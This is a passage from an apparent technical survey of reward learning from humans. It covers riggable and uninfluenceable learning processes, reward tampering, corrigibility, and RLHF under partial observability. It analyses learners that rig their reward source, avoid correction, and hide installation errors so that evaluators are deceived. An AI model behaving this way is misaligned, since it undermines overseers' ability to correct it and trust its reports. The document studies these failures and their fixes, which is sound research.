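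The theorem is less useful than it sounds, partly because no assistant can create arbitrary dynamics. The proof also builds the identifying policy from the true reward, which is what the learner is trying to find. A learner with a guess at the reward can check it in one episode by playing the policy that would identify that guess, but the theorem doesn't help it arrive at the guess. The construction also makes the human exactly indifferent between two actions in every state but one, and relies on her choosing the intended action each time, which a real person would not do with so many ties.

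The practical algorithm is much less demanding. In each episode the learner picks a reward function at random from those that satisfy its constraints, commits to the policy that would be best if this guess were right, and adds the human's response to the constraints. It never chooses a policy just to learn. Its average loss still shrinks to zero if the human breaks ties at random and every wrong guess that leads to poor cooperation can also produce a response that contradicts the guess.

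The main test, Maze-Maker, is a 7 × 7 grid of cells with locked doors between them. At each step the learner unlocks two of the doors around a cart, and a simulated human tries to move the cart through one of them. The grid contains three rewards, worth 1, 2 and 3, and each disappears when the cart reaches it. Only the human knows where the rewards are.

When the human was optimal and her full policy was visible, the interactive learner did clearly better after a few episodes than standard inverse reinforcement learning, which used only her response to the first, random policy. However, the interactive learner had more data in this comparison, as well as more varied data. A second experiment was fairer because the standard method also received a new path in every episode, though always from the first maze. The human in this experiment was Boltzmann-rational, and the learner was not given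 her β. More paths improved the standard method's estimate, but paths from new mazes improved the interactive learner's estimate much more. The pattern was the same in randomly generated environments with 200 states.

### Recommendations that people can ignore

A learner can get informative responses by changing people's options, as a maze does, or by changing what they expect. In *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (Alanqary, Baba and colleagues, 2026), a moderator recommends actions to several players whose utilities it doesn't know, as a navigation service recommends routes to drivers. It announces how likely it is to recommend each combination of routes, then tells each driver only her own route. She can infer from the probabilities and her own route where the others are likely to go, and she may ignore the advice.

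What the moderator can learn depends on how the drivers respond. Suppose it recommends a side road to a driver who prefers the ring road to the side road, and the motorway to both. If she always responds optimally, she takes the motorway, and the moderator can't learn how she ranks the other two roads. A noisier driver with the same preferences sometimes takes the ring road, so the moderator learns that she also prefers it to the side road. The moderator can then change its recommendations, and with them the traffic she expects, to find the point at which she stops preferring one route to another. This is the same binary search that Amin and Singh use with lotteries.

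Alanqary and colleagues prove that noisy responses of this kind identify each player's utilities in almost all games, up to a positive scale and shifts that don't affect her choices. The result excludes games with an action that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Exact best responses don't always identify the utilities. In the paper's counterexample, a player has four actions and the opponent has two, and two sets of utilities that differ by more than scale and such shifts lead to the same best response to every possible recommendation.

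Earlier results on noisy comparisons relied on the exact Boltzmann probabilities to recover the size of a preference. Here the moderator uses only which deviations ever occur, not how often, so it doesn't need to know how rational the players are. But the players must deviate only to actions at least as good as the recommended one. A driver who sometimes takes a worse road by mistake would mislead the moderator, and one who follows the advice out of habit would appear to have no better route.

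The method also needs many recommendation schemes. Their number grows with the number of combinations of actions, and ten drivers with three routes each already have 59,049 combinations. But good advice doesn't require full knowledge of the utilities. Under another algorithm by Alanqary and colleagues, the players' total incentive to deviate grows only logarithmically over time, even when they give exact best responses.

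### People who are still finding out what they like

So far we have assumed that the person knows her own reward. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) dropped this assumption in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*. A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice between options with unknown payoffs. In their version, a robot assists a human who is learning about the payoffs as she plays. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that their results are about how well the robot can help, not about recovering the reward.

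Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found simulated cases where a beginner's behaviour is better evidence of her preferences than an expert's. In the simplest, one button usually gives an apple and another usually gives a banana, and the learner must infer which fruit a person prefers. Suppose the buttons are so unreliable that each gives either fruit half the time. An expert knows that her choice makes no difference and presses at random, so her behaviour reveals nothing about which fruit she prefers. A beginner who gets an apple from the first button is likely to press it again if she likes apples and to switch if she doesn't, so the learner can infer her preference from how she responds to the fruit she gets. If she values a fruit she likes at 1 and one she dislikes at −1, and expects nothing from the untried button, a Boltzmann model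 with β = 1 gives a 73% chance that she repeats the choice after a fruit she likes and a 27% chance after one she dislikes.

Giles and Chan extended this to a case with four reward functions that differ by potential shaping, so an expert behaves the same under all of them. After 500 demonstrations by an expert, the learner knew no more about which reward function was right than at the start, while 500 by a beginner with β = 5 made it almost certain. But in a slippery 5 × 5 grid, beginners were more informative than experts at β = 2, when everyone's choices were noisy, and less informative at β = 10.

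The advantage also depends on knowing that the person is a beginner. The grid had 25 possible reward functions, so the learner initially gave the true one a probability of 4%. When it modelled a beginner as an expert, or the reverse, 181 demonstrations barely raised this figure. When it correctly modelled the person as a beginner but had one parameter of her learning rule wrong, the probability still reached at least 20% over a wide range of errors. Giles and Chan think this justifies letting demonstrators practise before anyone collects data, although practice would also remove the evidence that beginners provide.

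The more general results in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* depend on how the person learns. An observer, which only watches, tries to shrink its average error towards zero.

| Assumption about the person | Her best option | Her long-run choice probabilities | Her full reward function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her average loss compared with the best choice shrinks to zero | Possible | Impossible in general | Impossible in general |
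| Her behaviour approaches a Boltzmann policy | Conjectured | Conjectured | Possible, up to a constant |

In the simplest setting, the observer can identify the best option simply by predicting that it is whichever one the person chose last. The observer's total loss then exceeds hers by at most 1. Recovering how much she values each option can be impossible, because someone who always picks the same option may like it far more than the others or may like them all equally, and the observer cannot tell which. A person who approaches a Boltzmann policy keeps trying inferior options at rates that reflect their value, so the observer can infer the rewards from how often she chooses each one. The error bound gets worse if she rarely tries some option.

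A learner able to act could get around the impossibility by taking away the person's usual choice, seeing what she picks next, and then taking that away too. This would show at least the order of her preferences, and offering her lotteries could show how far apart they are. The paper leaves open how much an observer could gain by acting through the person.

### Training people to answer as the model expects

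In RLHF, developers usually choose a model of human behaviour and hope that people fit it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to get people to fit the model. They studied tasks where a person compares two short stretches of behaviour, and there are several plausible models of how she chooses. Under the partial return model, she prefers the stretch that collects more reward. Under the regret model, she prefers the one whose decisions were closer to optimal. A vehicle that picks up a coin while driving away from a large prize does well under the partial return model and badly under the regret model.

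The subjects first learned the rules and point values of a delivery game, so the experimenters knew the reward the answers should reflect. In one experiment, with 124 subjects, some saw each stretch's partial return next to it, some saw its regret, and a control group saw neither. In another, with ten subjects in each group, the experimenters taught people to work out one of these quantities themselves. Both interventions made the answers fit the intended model significantly better. Rewording the question had significant effects only for some models in some settings.

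It is less clear that the answers became more informative. When subjects saw the figures, the reward functions Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues inferred from their answers led to near-optimal play more often than those from the control group, for nearly every amount of data. Training people to use regret had a similar benefit. The answers of people trained to use partial return fitted that model better than the control group's did, but the reward functions inferred from them did comparatively poorly. When the experimenters trained people on one game and tested them on another, the partial return training carried over but the regret training did not, perhaps because it had tired them.

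A better fit to people's answers therefore can't show that an intervention reveals what they want. If annotators learned always to choose the longer text, a model of that rule would fit their answers perfectly, but the answers would contain no information about anything else they wanted. An intervention reveals preferences only if people with different preferences give different answers after it, and the learner can infer the preferences from those answers.

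The delivery game meets this requirement only in a limited sense. In most conditions the intervention brought the inferred rewards closer to a known answer, so it can help people express a reward they already have in mind. But the subjects had learned that reward from the experimenters earlier in the same study and had little reason to hold a different view. The displayed figures were also always correct, so the results don't distinguish subjects who used them to apply their own judgement from subjects who copied them. A developer who wants to know what makes an essay good has no correct figure to display. Training annotators to judge essays by a particular standard might clarify their own standard or replace it, and both would look like better agreement with the model.

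### A known influence on a fixed reward

To combine evidence from several situations, the learner must know how each one looked to the person. In the mazes, the human sees the learner's policy and both know how the doors work. If the robot rolls up the rug while she is out and she doesn't notice, her next detour will mislead the learner, as the walk to the closed café did. The learner also needs the right model of how she turns her reward into choices. Walls are therefore a safer experimental tool than promotion, because a wall changes the options, which the behaviour model already includes. With random promotion, the learner couldn't tell whether the promoted or the unpromoted choices showed what the customer wanted.

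The reward must also stay the same throughout. Suppose the curtain is closed and the person doesn't mind the rug at all, so she crosses it, and the learner infers that c is at most 2. The robot then praises the rug until she would lose 5 by stepping on it. She now goes round in the same room, and the learner infers that c is at least 2. Only c = 2 satisfies both inequalities, but c was really 0 at first and 5 later. If the robot lengthened the detour by two steps and she still took it, c would have to be at least 4, and no value would fit all the observations. The learner could then detect an error, but couldn't tell whether her wants had changed or its model of her had been wrong from the start.

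## What goes wrong when the learner is scored by a reward it is still learning?

If the designer scores the learner by whatever reward function it infers, the learner gains by inferring one that is easy to satisfy. So far the learner has had no such incentive. The shopping site misjudged its customer's taste only as a side effect of promoting A.

Suppose the site treats the customer's first choice as proof of her taste, and then earns a score for satisfying that taste over the next year. Satisfying a taste for A scores 10 because A is always in stock, while a taste for B scores 1 because B is usually sold out. The customer from the earlier example, who mildly prefers B, picks A 27% of the time if the site leaves her alone and 73% if it promotes A. Promoting A therefore raises the expected score from 3.4 to 7.6, so the site does best by promoting it, even if it can predict exactly what she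 would have chosen without the promotion.

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes how a conflict between learning future values and following current ones gives an agent a motive to manipulate what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of learners that infer a reward function while pursuing it. If developers finish fitting the reward before they train the learner on it, the learner's actions cannot change the fit.

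### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable

A complete history h lists every action the learner takes and every observation it receives. An environment μ gives the probability of each observation after any sequence of earlier events. The learner doesn't know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior ξ over the possible ones. A reward-learning process ρ is any rule that turns a complete history into a probability distribution over reward functions, P(R | h, ρ). This definition is broad enough to include the rule "use the reward written on this piece of paper", even if the learner can change what is written.

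A designer who scores the learner by the reward it ends up with is asking it to find the policy π that maximises

V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) · Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R(h).

In this formula, the history determines both how well things went according to R, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, and how much weight R gets. A policy can therefore raise V either by improving the outcome or by changing the weights on the reward functions used to score it.

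To isolate the second effect, we can average the reward functions themselves and leave out how well the learner did on them:

e(π) = Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) · Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R.

This expected learned reward is a mixture of the candidate reward functions, weighted by how likely the learner is to end up with each. The process is riggable if the learner's policy can change the mixture, either at the start or from some later point, and unriggable otherwise.

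An uninfluenceable process has to meet a stricter condition. There must be a rule η that assigns reward functions to environments, such that

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ).

In an uninfluenceable process, the environment determines the reward, and the history matters only as evidence about which environment the learner is in. No policy can make a learner expect its beliefs about the environment to move in a particular direction, so every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

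### Asking a parent about a career

In the main example from Armstrong and colleagues, a child is deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child, who is the learner, asks one parent and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier reward to earn, so the child scores 10 for the answer "banker" and 1 for "doctor". The learning process is the same in every row of this table, and only the child's prior over the parents' answers changes.

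| Prior over the parents' answers | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say banker or both say doctor, 50% each | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations, 25% each | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother says banker and the father says doctor, for certain | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

In the first row, the parents agree, so there is a fact about which career is right, and the child can learn it by asking either one. In the last row, the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask, and gets 10 by asking the mother.

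No fact about the world settles the right career in the middle row, though the row looks as harmless as the first because the child can't make either answer more likely. In the world where the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, a child who asks the mother becomes certain that banking is right, while a child who asks the father becomes equally certain of medicine. A fact that settled the matter would have to favour both careers in that same world.

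The chance of hearing "banker" from the mother exceeds the chance of hearing it from the father by P(mother banker, father doctor) − P(mother doctor, father banker), so the process is unriggable only when these two probabilities are equal. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, an informal companion to the theory, points out that this equality is easily broken. Suppose the child starts in the middle row and learns from the mother's diary that she is 80% likely to say banker, while the father remains at 50%. The expected score is now 8.2 from asking the mother and 5.5 from asking the father, so the child has a reason to ask the mother. If the parents had agreed on an answer beforehand, the diary would have changed the child's expectations about both of them equally.

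Giving the learner one small new ability can also make a process riggable. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that guards the private part of a forum and earns a reward for admitting users who know the password. The process is safe if the bot can only check passwords or send a fixed message asking for one. If it can send any message, the best policy is to tell everyone the password and let them in. *Reward function learning the value function* compares this to a read-only list that becomes editable as the learner gets more powerful. So a designer can't certify a learning process once and reuse it for a more capable learner.

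### A chess player that tries to lose

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides which side a learner plays in a game of chess. After heads, it plays white and gets a reward of 1 if white wins. After tails, it plays black and gets a reward of 1 if white doesn't win. Before the toss, the learner can take an action that swaps the two reward functions without changing which side it plays after each result.

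The swap doesn't affect the expected learned reward, because each reward function still has a 50% chance. But a learner that swaps and then plays white gets its reward when white fails to win. Losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one, so the best policy is to swap and then lose. Against an equal opponent, this raises the expected score from about 0.5 to nearly 1.

Unriggability doesn't prevent this because it constrains the average of R, while the learner's score depends on R(h), the reward function applied to what actually happened. The swap changes which reward goes with which side of the board, and the average doesn't reflect that pairing.

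Unriggability also allows a learner to replace a person's decision with a random one. Suppose a household robot expects its owner to decide tomorrow whether it should cook or tidy, and thinks both are equally likely. If its learning process would accept a coin toss instead, the robot can toss the coin today and start a day early. This leaves the average reward function unchanged but takes away the owner's say in the decision.

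Armstrong and colleagues prove that unriggable processes are nevertheless almost the same as uninfluenceable ones. For any unriggable process, another set of environments gives every history the same probability as the original set does, and an uninfluenceable process on those environments has the same expected reward after every history. The two processes therefore have the same best policy.

*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* illustrates the theorem with a ghost that has an opinion about the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child asks. If the ghost is equally likely to favour either career, the child hears "banker" half the time from either parent, as in the middle row of the table. But now the child has a fact to discover, the ghost's opinion. The arrangement is also robust to new information, because reading the ghost's diary changes what the child expects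 from both parents.

We can redescribe the chess example in the same way. Suppose a hidden fact determines from the start whether the learner's goal is for white to win or for white not to win. The coin then assigns the learner the side that matches this goal, or the opposite side if the learner has taken the swap action. Every history is as likely as before, but the learner now has no influence on its goal and uses the swap action to play for the side it needs to lose.

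The theorem guarantees that an unriggable learner behaves as if it were discovering a fact, but that fact might be one nobody cares about. If we keep the four original combinations of the parents' answers, the construction assigns the world where both say banker a reward of 1½ times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward, or 14.5. A world where they disagree gets the average of the two rewards, or 5.5. Once the mother has said banker, these two worlds are equally likely, and their rewards average exactly 10.

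### Losing under every candidate reward

Riggable processes can lead to a stranger failure. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1 whichever career is right, and the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor.

| | Score if banking is right | Score if medicine is right |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother, who says banker | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father, who says doctor | 10 | 1 |

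Asking the father is better in both columns, but the child's choice also determines which column counts. Asking the mother leads to a score of 9 and asking the father to a score of 1, so the child asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, meaning that the learner follows one policy even though another is guaranteed to do better under every reward function it might learn.

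They prove that a learner with an unriggable process never does this when it follows its best policy. If one policy beats another with certainty, then for each candidate reward there is a threshold that the better policy always exceeds and the worse one never reaches. In an unriggable process, both policies lead to the same mixture of rewards, so the average threshold is the same for both, and the better policy must have the higher value.

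For any riggable process, there is provably a relabelling of the candidate rewards under which the best policy sacrifices reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each candidate with another reward function and changes nothing else in the process. The proof starts from a point where two actions lead to different expected rewards. The new rewards are set so that the first action loses 1 under every candidate but leads the learner to a reward worth 2 more. The best policy therefore takes the first action, losing 1 to gain 2.

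The theorem shows that a riggable learning process doesn't itself prevent the learner from sacrificing reward, so the designer is relying on the particular rewards to prevent it. Not every riggable learner will sacrifice reward. The child in the original example doesn't, because asking the mother carries no extra penalty. Avoiding a guaranteed loss of reward is also a low standard, since the chess player that tries to lose meets it.

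### What trained learners did

Armstrong and colleagues tested these predictions in a small gridworld. A pile of money is just north of the learner's starting square, and a stethoscope is just south. The father is one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. The banker reward gives 10 for reaching the money, the doctor reward gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and each step subtracts 0.1 under both. The first parent the learner visits determines which reward applies. If it visits neither, its score is the average of the two rewards.

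They trained learners 1,000 times for each prior, using Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method. They compared each standard learner with a counterfactual learner, whose reward is always the one the mother would name, whether or not it asks her. They treated the reward she would name as correct, so "true score" in this table means the score under that reward.

| Parents' answers | What the standard learner does | Nominal score | True score | Counterfactual learner |
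|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | Takes the money at once, 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | Fetches the stethoscope, 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | Asks the mother, 5.0 |
| Both agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | The same, 5.2 |

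In the first row, the standard learner walks four extra steps to ask a question even though it already knows the answer. The process counts only answers the learner has received, so knowing what the mother would say isn't enough. This is a case of certain loss, because going straight to the money would have been better under both rewards.

The second row is more worrying. Both parents would say doctor, so the learner can't get the answer it would score best on by choosing whom to ask, but it can refuse to ask. Asking the father and fetching the stethoscope would score only 0.7. If the learner doesn't ask, it stays uncertain and is scored by the average of the two rewards, which gives 5 for the money, minus 0.1 for the step. The learner therefore avoids asking a question whose answer it can already predict. This result depends on how the designer chose to score a learner that hasn't asked.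 If the process had assigned the doctor reward whenever the learner could predict that both parents would name it, the learner would have gained nothing by not asking.

In the third row, the learner asks the father because he is closer. The parents disagree half the time, and when they do, the learner fetches the wrong object and scores −0.3, which lowers its true average to 2.45. The loss comes entirely from the designers' decision to count the mother's answer as correct. If they had chosen the father's answer instead, the standard learner's policy would have been perfect. The experiment therefore shows that an unriggable learner will pick its source for convenience, which is harmful only if some sources are better than others.

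### Feedback tampering as a path in a diagram

Finding these incentives by calculating the best policy is only practical in tiny worlds. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, look for them in causal influence diagrams, which have one kind of node for the learner's decisions, another for its score and a third for everything else. Arrows show causes and the information available at each decision.

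A learner has a reason to change a variable only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its actions to the variable and on to its score. If every route from the variable to the score passes through the learner's own later actions, the learner's only reason to affect the variable is to make it more informative. If some route bypasses those actions, the learner may gain by controlling the variable, which Everitt and Hutter call a tampering incentive. In the shopping example, promotion affects her choice, her choice determines the inferred taste, and the inferred taste determines the score, without any later action by the site along that route.

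In one example, a learner on a grid with rocks and diamonds gets feedback on which objects to collect. An expert gives correct feedback, while a fool says that both rocks and diamonds are valuable. A learner that believes whatever it hears scores higher by visiting the fool, because every object then counts toward its reward.

One fix, called uninfluenceable reward modelling, scores the learner by the person's actual reward function instead of the learned one. The learner can't observe the actual function, so it has to treat feedback as evidence about that function. If it knows that the fool always gives the same answer, it learns nothing from the fool and has no reason to ask him.

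In the promotion example, suppose the site assigns equal probability to t = +1 and t = −1 and has the correct promotion strength, k = 2. If it promotes A and she picks A, its probability that she likes A rises to 57%. If she picks B, that probability falls to 15%. The site assigns an 84% probability to her picking A, so the weighted average of the two results is exactly 50%, the starting value. Promotion makes her more likely to pick A but makes that choice weaker evidence that she likes A, and the two effects cancel.

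Now suppose the site's inference ignores promotion. Its estimate moves to 73% if she picks A and to 27% if she picks B. She still picks A 84% of the time, so promotion raises the average estimate to 66%. The process has become riggable because the behaviour model is wrong. A site that also ignored promotion when it planned would see no advantage in promoting A. But a site trained by trial and error can learn to promote A without predicting the advantage, because promotion leads to higher scores and training reinforces it.

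Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that the method depends on the designer correctly specifying how feedback relates to the actual reward. The learner can't discover this relationship from data because nobody observes the actual reward. If the designer mistakenly gives a fool and an expert equal credibility, the learner may ask both and average their answers. Assuming people are Boltzmann-rational doesn't help when the learner has tampered with their feedback, because tampered feedback may not follow that model.

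Their argument also assumes that feedback has no side effects. If people enjoy giving praise, for instance, the learner has a reason to elicit it that is unrelated to information. Even without side effects, a learner that seeks only better information may get it in bad ways, such as forceful interrogation.

### Scoring the learner by its current estimate

Another way to keep the learner from gaining by tampering is to score each plan by the learner's current estimate of the reward, so that later changes to the estimate can't raise the plan's score. Everitt and Hutter show that the result depends on whether the learner accounts for those changes when it predicts its own behaviour.

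In another version of the grid, the learner starts with a faulty reward function that favours rocks, and visiting the user would correct it to favour diamonds. A learner that anticipates the correction will avoid the user, because it would stop collecting rocks afterwards. A learner that plans as if its current reward function won't change doesn't avoid the user. When it happens to pass by, it accepts the correction and then collects diamonds.

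The second learner has no incentive to prevent correction or to seek it. It also can't prepare for a change of goal. A learner that is uncertain about a fixed but hidden reward would be more careful about irreversible actions that the user might later object to.

### Asking what the learner would have been told

Armstrong and colleagues propose a different repair, which can make any reward-learning process uninfluenceable. They illustrate it with a reward written in an envelope. If the designer tells the learner to maximise the reward that someone wrote an hour ago, the learner can't affect it. If the designer tells it to maximise whatever reward the envelope will contain in an hour, the learner can write its own. The repair is to tell the learner to maximise the reward that the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the learner on. The learner can still write a message,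 but this won't change what would otherwise have been there.

Formally, the designer fixes a default policy π₀, and the reward in each environment μ is the one the learner would have inferred by following it:

P(R | η, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) · P(R | h, ρ).

The learner's actual policy doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so it can't affect the reward, only how well the learner does on it. In the gridworld, the counterfactual learner's default policy was to walk straight to the mother, so it could skip the walk when it already knew her answer.

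Everitt and Hutter apply the same idea to the expert and the fool. Their safe default policy explores only the left half of the grid, where it can meet the expert but not the fool. The learner may go anywhere, but it evaluates its plans by the feedback it would have received on the left. A simple reward model is enough because it is applied only to feedback that nobody has tampered with.

### What the repair requires

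The learner needs a causal model that can predict feedback the human never gave. In the shopping example with a default of no promotion, it has to predict what the customer would have picked if A had not been promoted. It can estimate this if it sometimes chooses at random not to promote A. Everitt and Hutter mention a proposal to train question-answering systems by randomising whether the user reads the answer, which would provide a similar comparison. The prediction becomes harder after years of influence, because the learner has to work out what the customer would choose if they had never used the site.

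Someone also has to choose the default, and a bad default causes errors that the learner can't influence. If the default in the gridworld had been to visit the father, the learner would have become a doctor in the world where the parents disagree. If the default had been to ask nobody, the reward would have stayed an even mixture, and the learner would have gone straight for the money even when both parents would have said doctor.

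In the savings account example, the customer's taste is t if the default excludes the reminder and t + k if the default includes it. The choice of default is therefore a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

The designer also has to define what counts as asking. Armstrong and colleagues note that a process like "ask a parent" requires defining both "ask" and "parent" in terms of what the learner can observe, and they leave this problem open. In a gridworld, asking means entering a square, but a chatbot could ask a leading question, ask again until the answer changes, or ask someone who is half asleep. The default policy therefore has to specify the kind of question as well as whom to ask.

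Even a perfect version of the repair controls only which reward function the learner ends up with. Suppose the instruction in the envelope is to maximise the number of times a day the owner says thank you. The learner can't change the instruction, but it could still earn a high score by pestering her for thanks.

### The conflict with later correction

Armstrong and colleagues concede that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable, because the learner can affect whether and how they modify it. To make the process uninfluenceable, designers therefore have to decide a great deal in advance. But designers often put a person in the loop because they expect to make mistakes and want to fix them later.

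Suppose a household robot's default policy is to stay switched off. After three days of use, its owner notices that its wheels are wearing out the rug and tells it to keep off the rug. She would have had no reason to say this if the robot had stayed switched off, so the counterfactual feedback doesn't include the instruction. As Everitt and Hutter point out, a counterfactual learner may ignore a real correction that nobody would have made under the default policy. A default policy in which someone asks her about the rug in advance would solve this problem, but the designer would have to anticipate it.

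Everitt and Hutter suggest combining two of the methods. The learner would plan for new information about the reward but ignore the possibility that people will change the learning process itself, so it would have no reason to resist such a change. If the process went wrong, its users could replace it with one that always returns the current reward function.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a way to turn nearly any goal into one that accepts updates. The learner predicts the reward it would get if it could prevent updates at no cost, and it pursues this predicted reward myopically, without planning for later rewards. Preventing an update gains it nothing, because the prediction already assumes that no update will happen. Hudson proves that these goals perform as well as any goal that accepts updates can. In experiments, they led to corrigible behaviour in gridworlds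 and, when applied through prompts, in language models. Such a learner lets people correct its goal, but the quality of the correction still depends on what those people know and how the learner has affected them.

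## What happens when the learner controls what the human sees?

A system trained on a finished reward model can't change the model, but if the evaluators couldn't see everything that mattered, it can still score well by doing whatever looked good to them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recounts an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and gave feedback on how well it grasped a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared on video to be holding it, so the evaluators approved. What they wanted hadn't changed, and they were wrong only about what had happened.

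### Feedback measures believed value

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model RLHF with an evaluator under partial observability, meaning that she sees only part of what happens. Let s be everything that happens in one attempt at a task, G(s) its total reward to her, and o the part she sees. After seeing o, she thinks that s happened with probability B(s | o), so she values the attempt at

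V(o) = Σ_s B(s | o) · G(s).

When she compares two attempts, she prefers the first with probability sigmoid(β·[V(o) − V(o′)]). This is the usual Boltzmann model with believed value in place of actual value.

Standard RLHF fits a reward model to the full record s, as though the evaluator had seen all of it. If each s always produces the same observation o, then with unlimited comparisons the fitted model gives s the score V(o), up to a constant. Two attempts that look the same to the evaluator therefore get the same score, even if they differ, and training maximises how good the attempts look on average. Lang and colleagues show that direct preference optimisation has the same problem.

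### An installation with hidden errors

In one of their examples, an agent installs software and the evaluator sees only a log. The agent first installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1 to the evaluator. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics chips. Success adds 10 to her total and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also add an instruction that discards error messages, and hiding a failure this way subtracts 1 more.

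After a hidden failure, the log shows only that the driver is installed, as it would if the agent had stopped after installing it. Suppose the evaluator thinks the two explanations are equally likely.

| After installing the driver, the agent | Actual value | The log shows | Believed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | Driver installed | −2 |
| Installs CUDA, with or without hiding errors | 11 | Driver and CUDA installed | 11 |
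| Fails, with errors logged | −4 | Driver installed, CUDA error | −4 |
| Fails, with errors hidden | −5 | Driver installed | −2 |

The believed value of −2 is the average of 1 and −5. A hidden failure is 1 worse than an open failure but looks 2 better. If the installation succeeds half the time, an agent that logs its errors earns 3.5 on average, while one that hides them earns 3 but appears to earn 4.5. RLHF therefore trains the agent to hide its errors.

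A more suspicious evaluator would prevent this. If she thinks the chance that a quiet log hides a failure is more than 5 in 6, a hidden failure looks worse to her than an open one, and hiding errors no longer helps the agent. When Lang and colleagues trained reward models on a simulated evaluator's choices, the agent's behaviour changed at exactly this threshold.

But suspicion causes a different mistake when the installation is unlikely to work. The last two columns of this table assume a 10% chance of success and an evaluator who is 90% sure that a quiet log hides a failure.

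| Policy | Actual value, 50% chance of success | Apparent value, 50% suspicion | Actual value, 10% chance of success | Apparent value, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

If an installation has only a 10% chance of success, the agent should stop rather than attempt it. But stopping leaves a log without errors, which this evaluator takes as a sign of concealment. RLHF therefore trains the agent to attempt the installation, because the evaluator can see from an error that the agent hid nothing.

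In this case, RLHF would not train the agent to stop, however suspicious the human is. An agent that tries CUDA and hides its errors leaves either the same quiet log as one that stops or a log showing a success, so overall it appears to do better.

How suspicious the evaluator should be of a quiet log depends on the agent's policy. A quiet log never hides a failure if the agent always stops, but it always does if the agent always tries and hides its errors. Lang and colleagues note that if the evaluator knew the policy and reasoned perfectly, the policy's average apparent value would equal its average actual value. But she can't know the final policy when she gives her feedback, because training produces that policy from the feedback.

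### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

To describe these two failures in general, Lang and colleagues measure how far appearances are from the truth. The overestimation error E⁺ of a policy is the average amount by which its attempts look better than they are, counting zero for attempts that don't. The underestimation error E⁻ is the same for attempts that look worse than they are. They then compare a policy with a reference policy, usually the one that is really best:

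- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher overestimation error than the reference and appears to perform better.
- Overjustification: the policy has a lower underestimation error than the reference and actually performs worse.

With a 50% chance of success, hiding errors raises E⁺ from 0 to 1.5 and the apparent value from 3.5 to 4.5, which is deceptive inflation. With a 10% chance, the needless attempt lowers E⁻ from 5.4 to 0 and the actual value from 1 to −2.5, which is overjustification. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

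Their main theorem proves that these are the only two ways to fail. Suppose that one policy is best in appearance but not in fact, and another is best in fact but not in appearance. Then the first must show deceptive inflation or overjustification relative to the second, or both. The proof uses the identity

apparent value = actual value + E⁺ − E⁻.

The first policy has the higher apparent value and the lower actual value, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. Either its E⁺ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its E⁻ is lower, which is overjustification. The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator.

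Both failures can also occur when a lack of output is a good sign. In a second example, the agent has installed the programming language Python and can add NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default the log records only errors, so a successful installation looks the same as no attempt. The agent can also produce a long log that proves success, but the evaluator would rather not read it.

If the evaluator assumes that a quiet log means success, RLHF trains the agent not to install NumPy. If she is sceptical, the agent learns to install it and produce the long log. With a 50% chance of success and a penalty of 1 for the long log, the agent's behaviour switches when she thinks a quiet log has a 30% chance of meaning success. The evaluator actually wants a quiet installation, but RLHF never trains the agent to do this, because it looks the same as doing nothing when it works and worse when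 it fails.

### Modelling what the evaluator believes

The obvious correction is to fit the reward using the evaluator's believed value. If the learner has access to B(s | o), it can attribute her approval to what she thought had happened. It would then treat her score for a quiet log as an average of her values for stopping and for a hidden failure, rather than as her opinion of either one.

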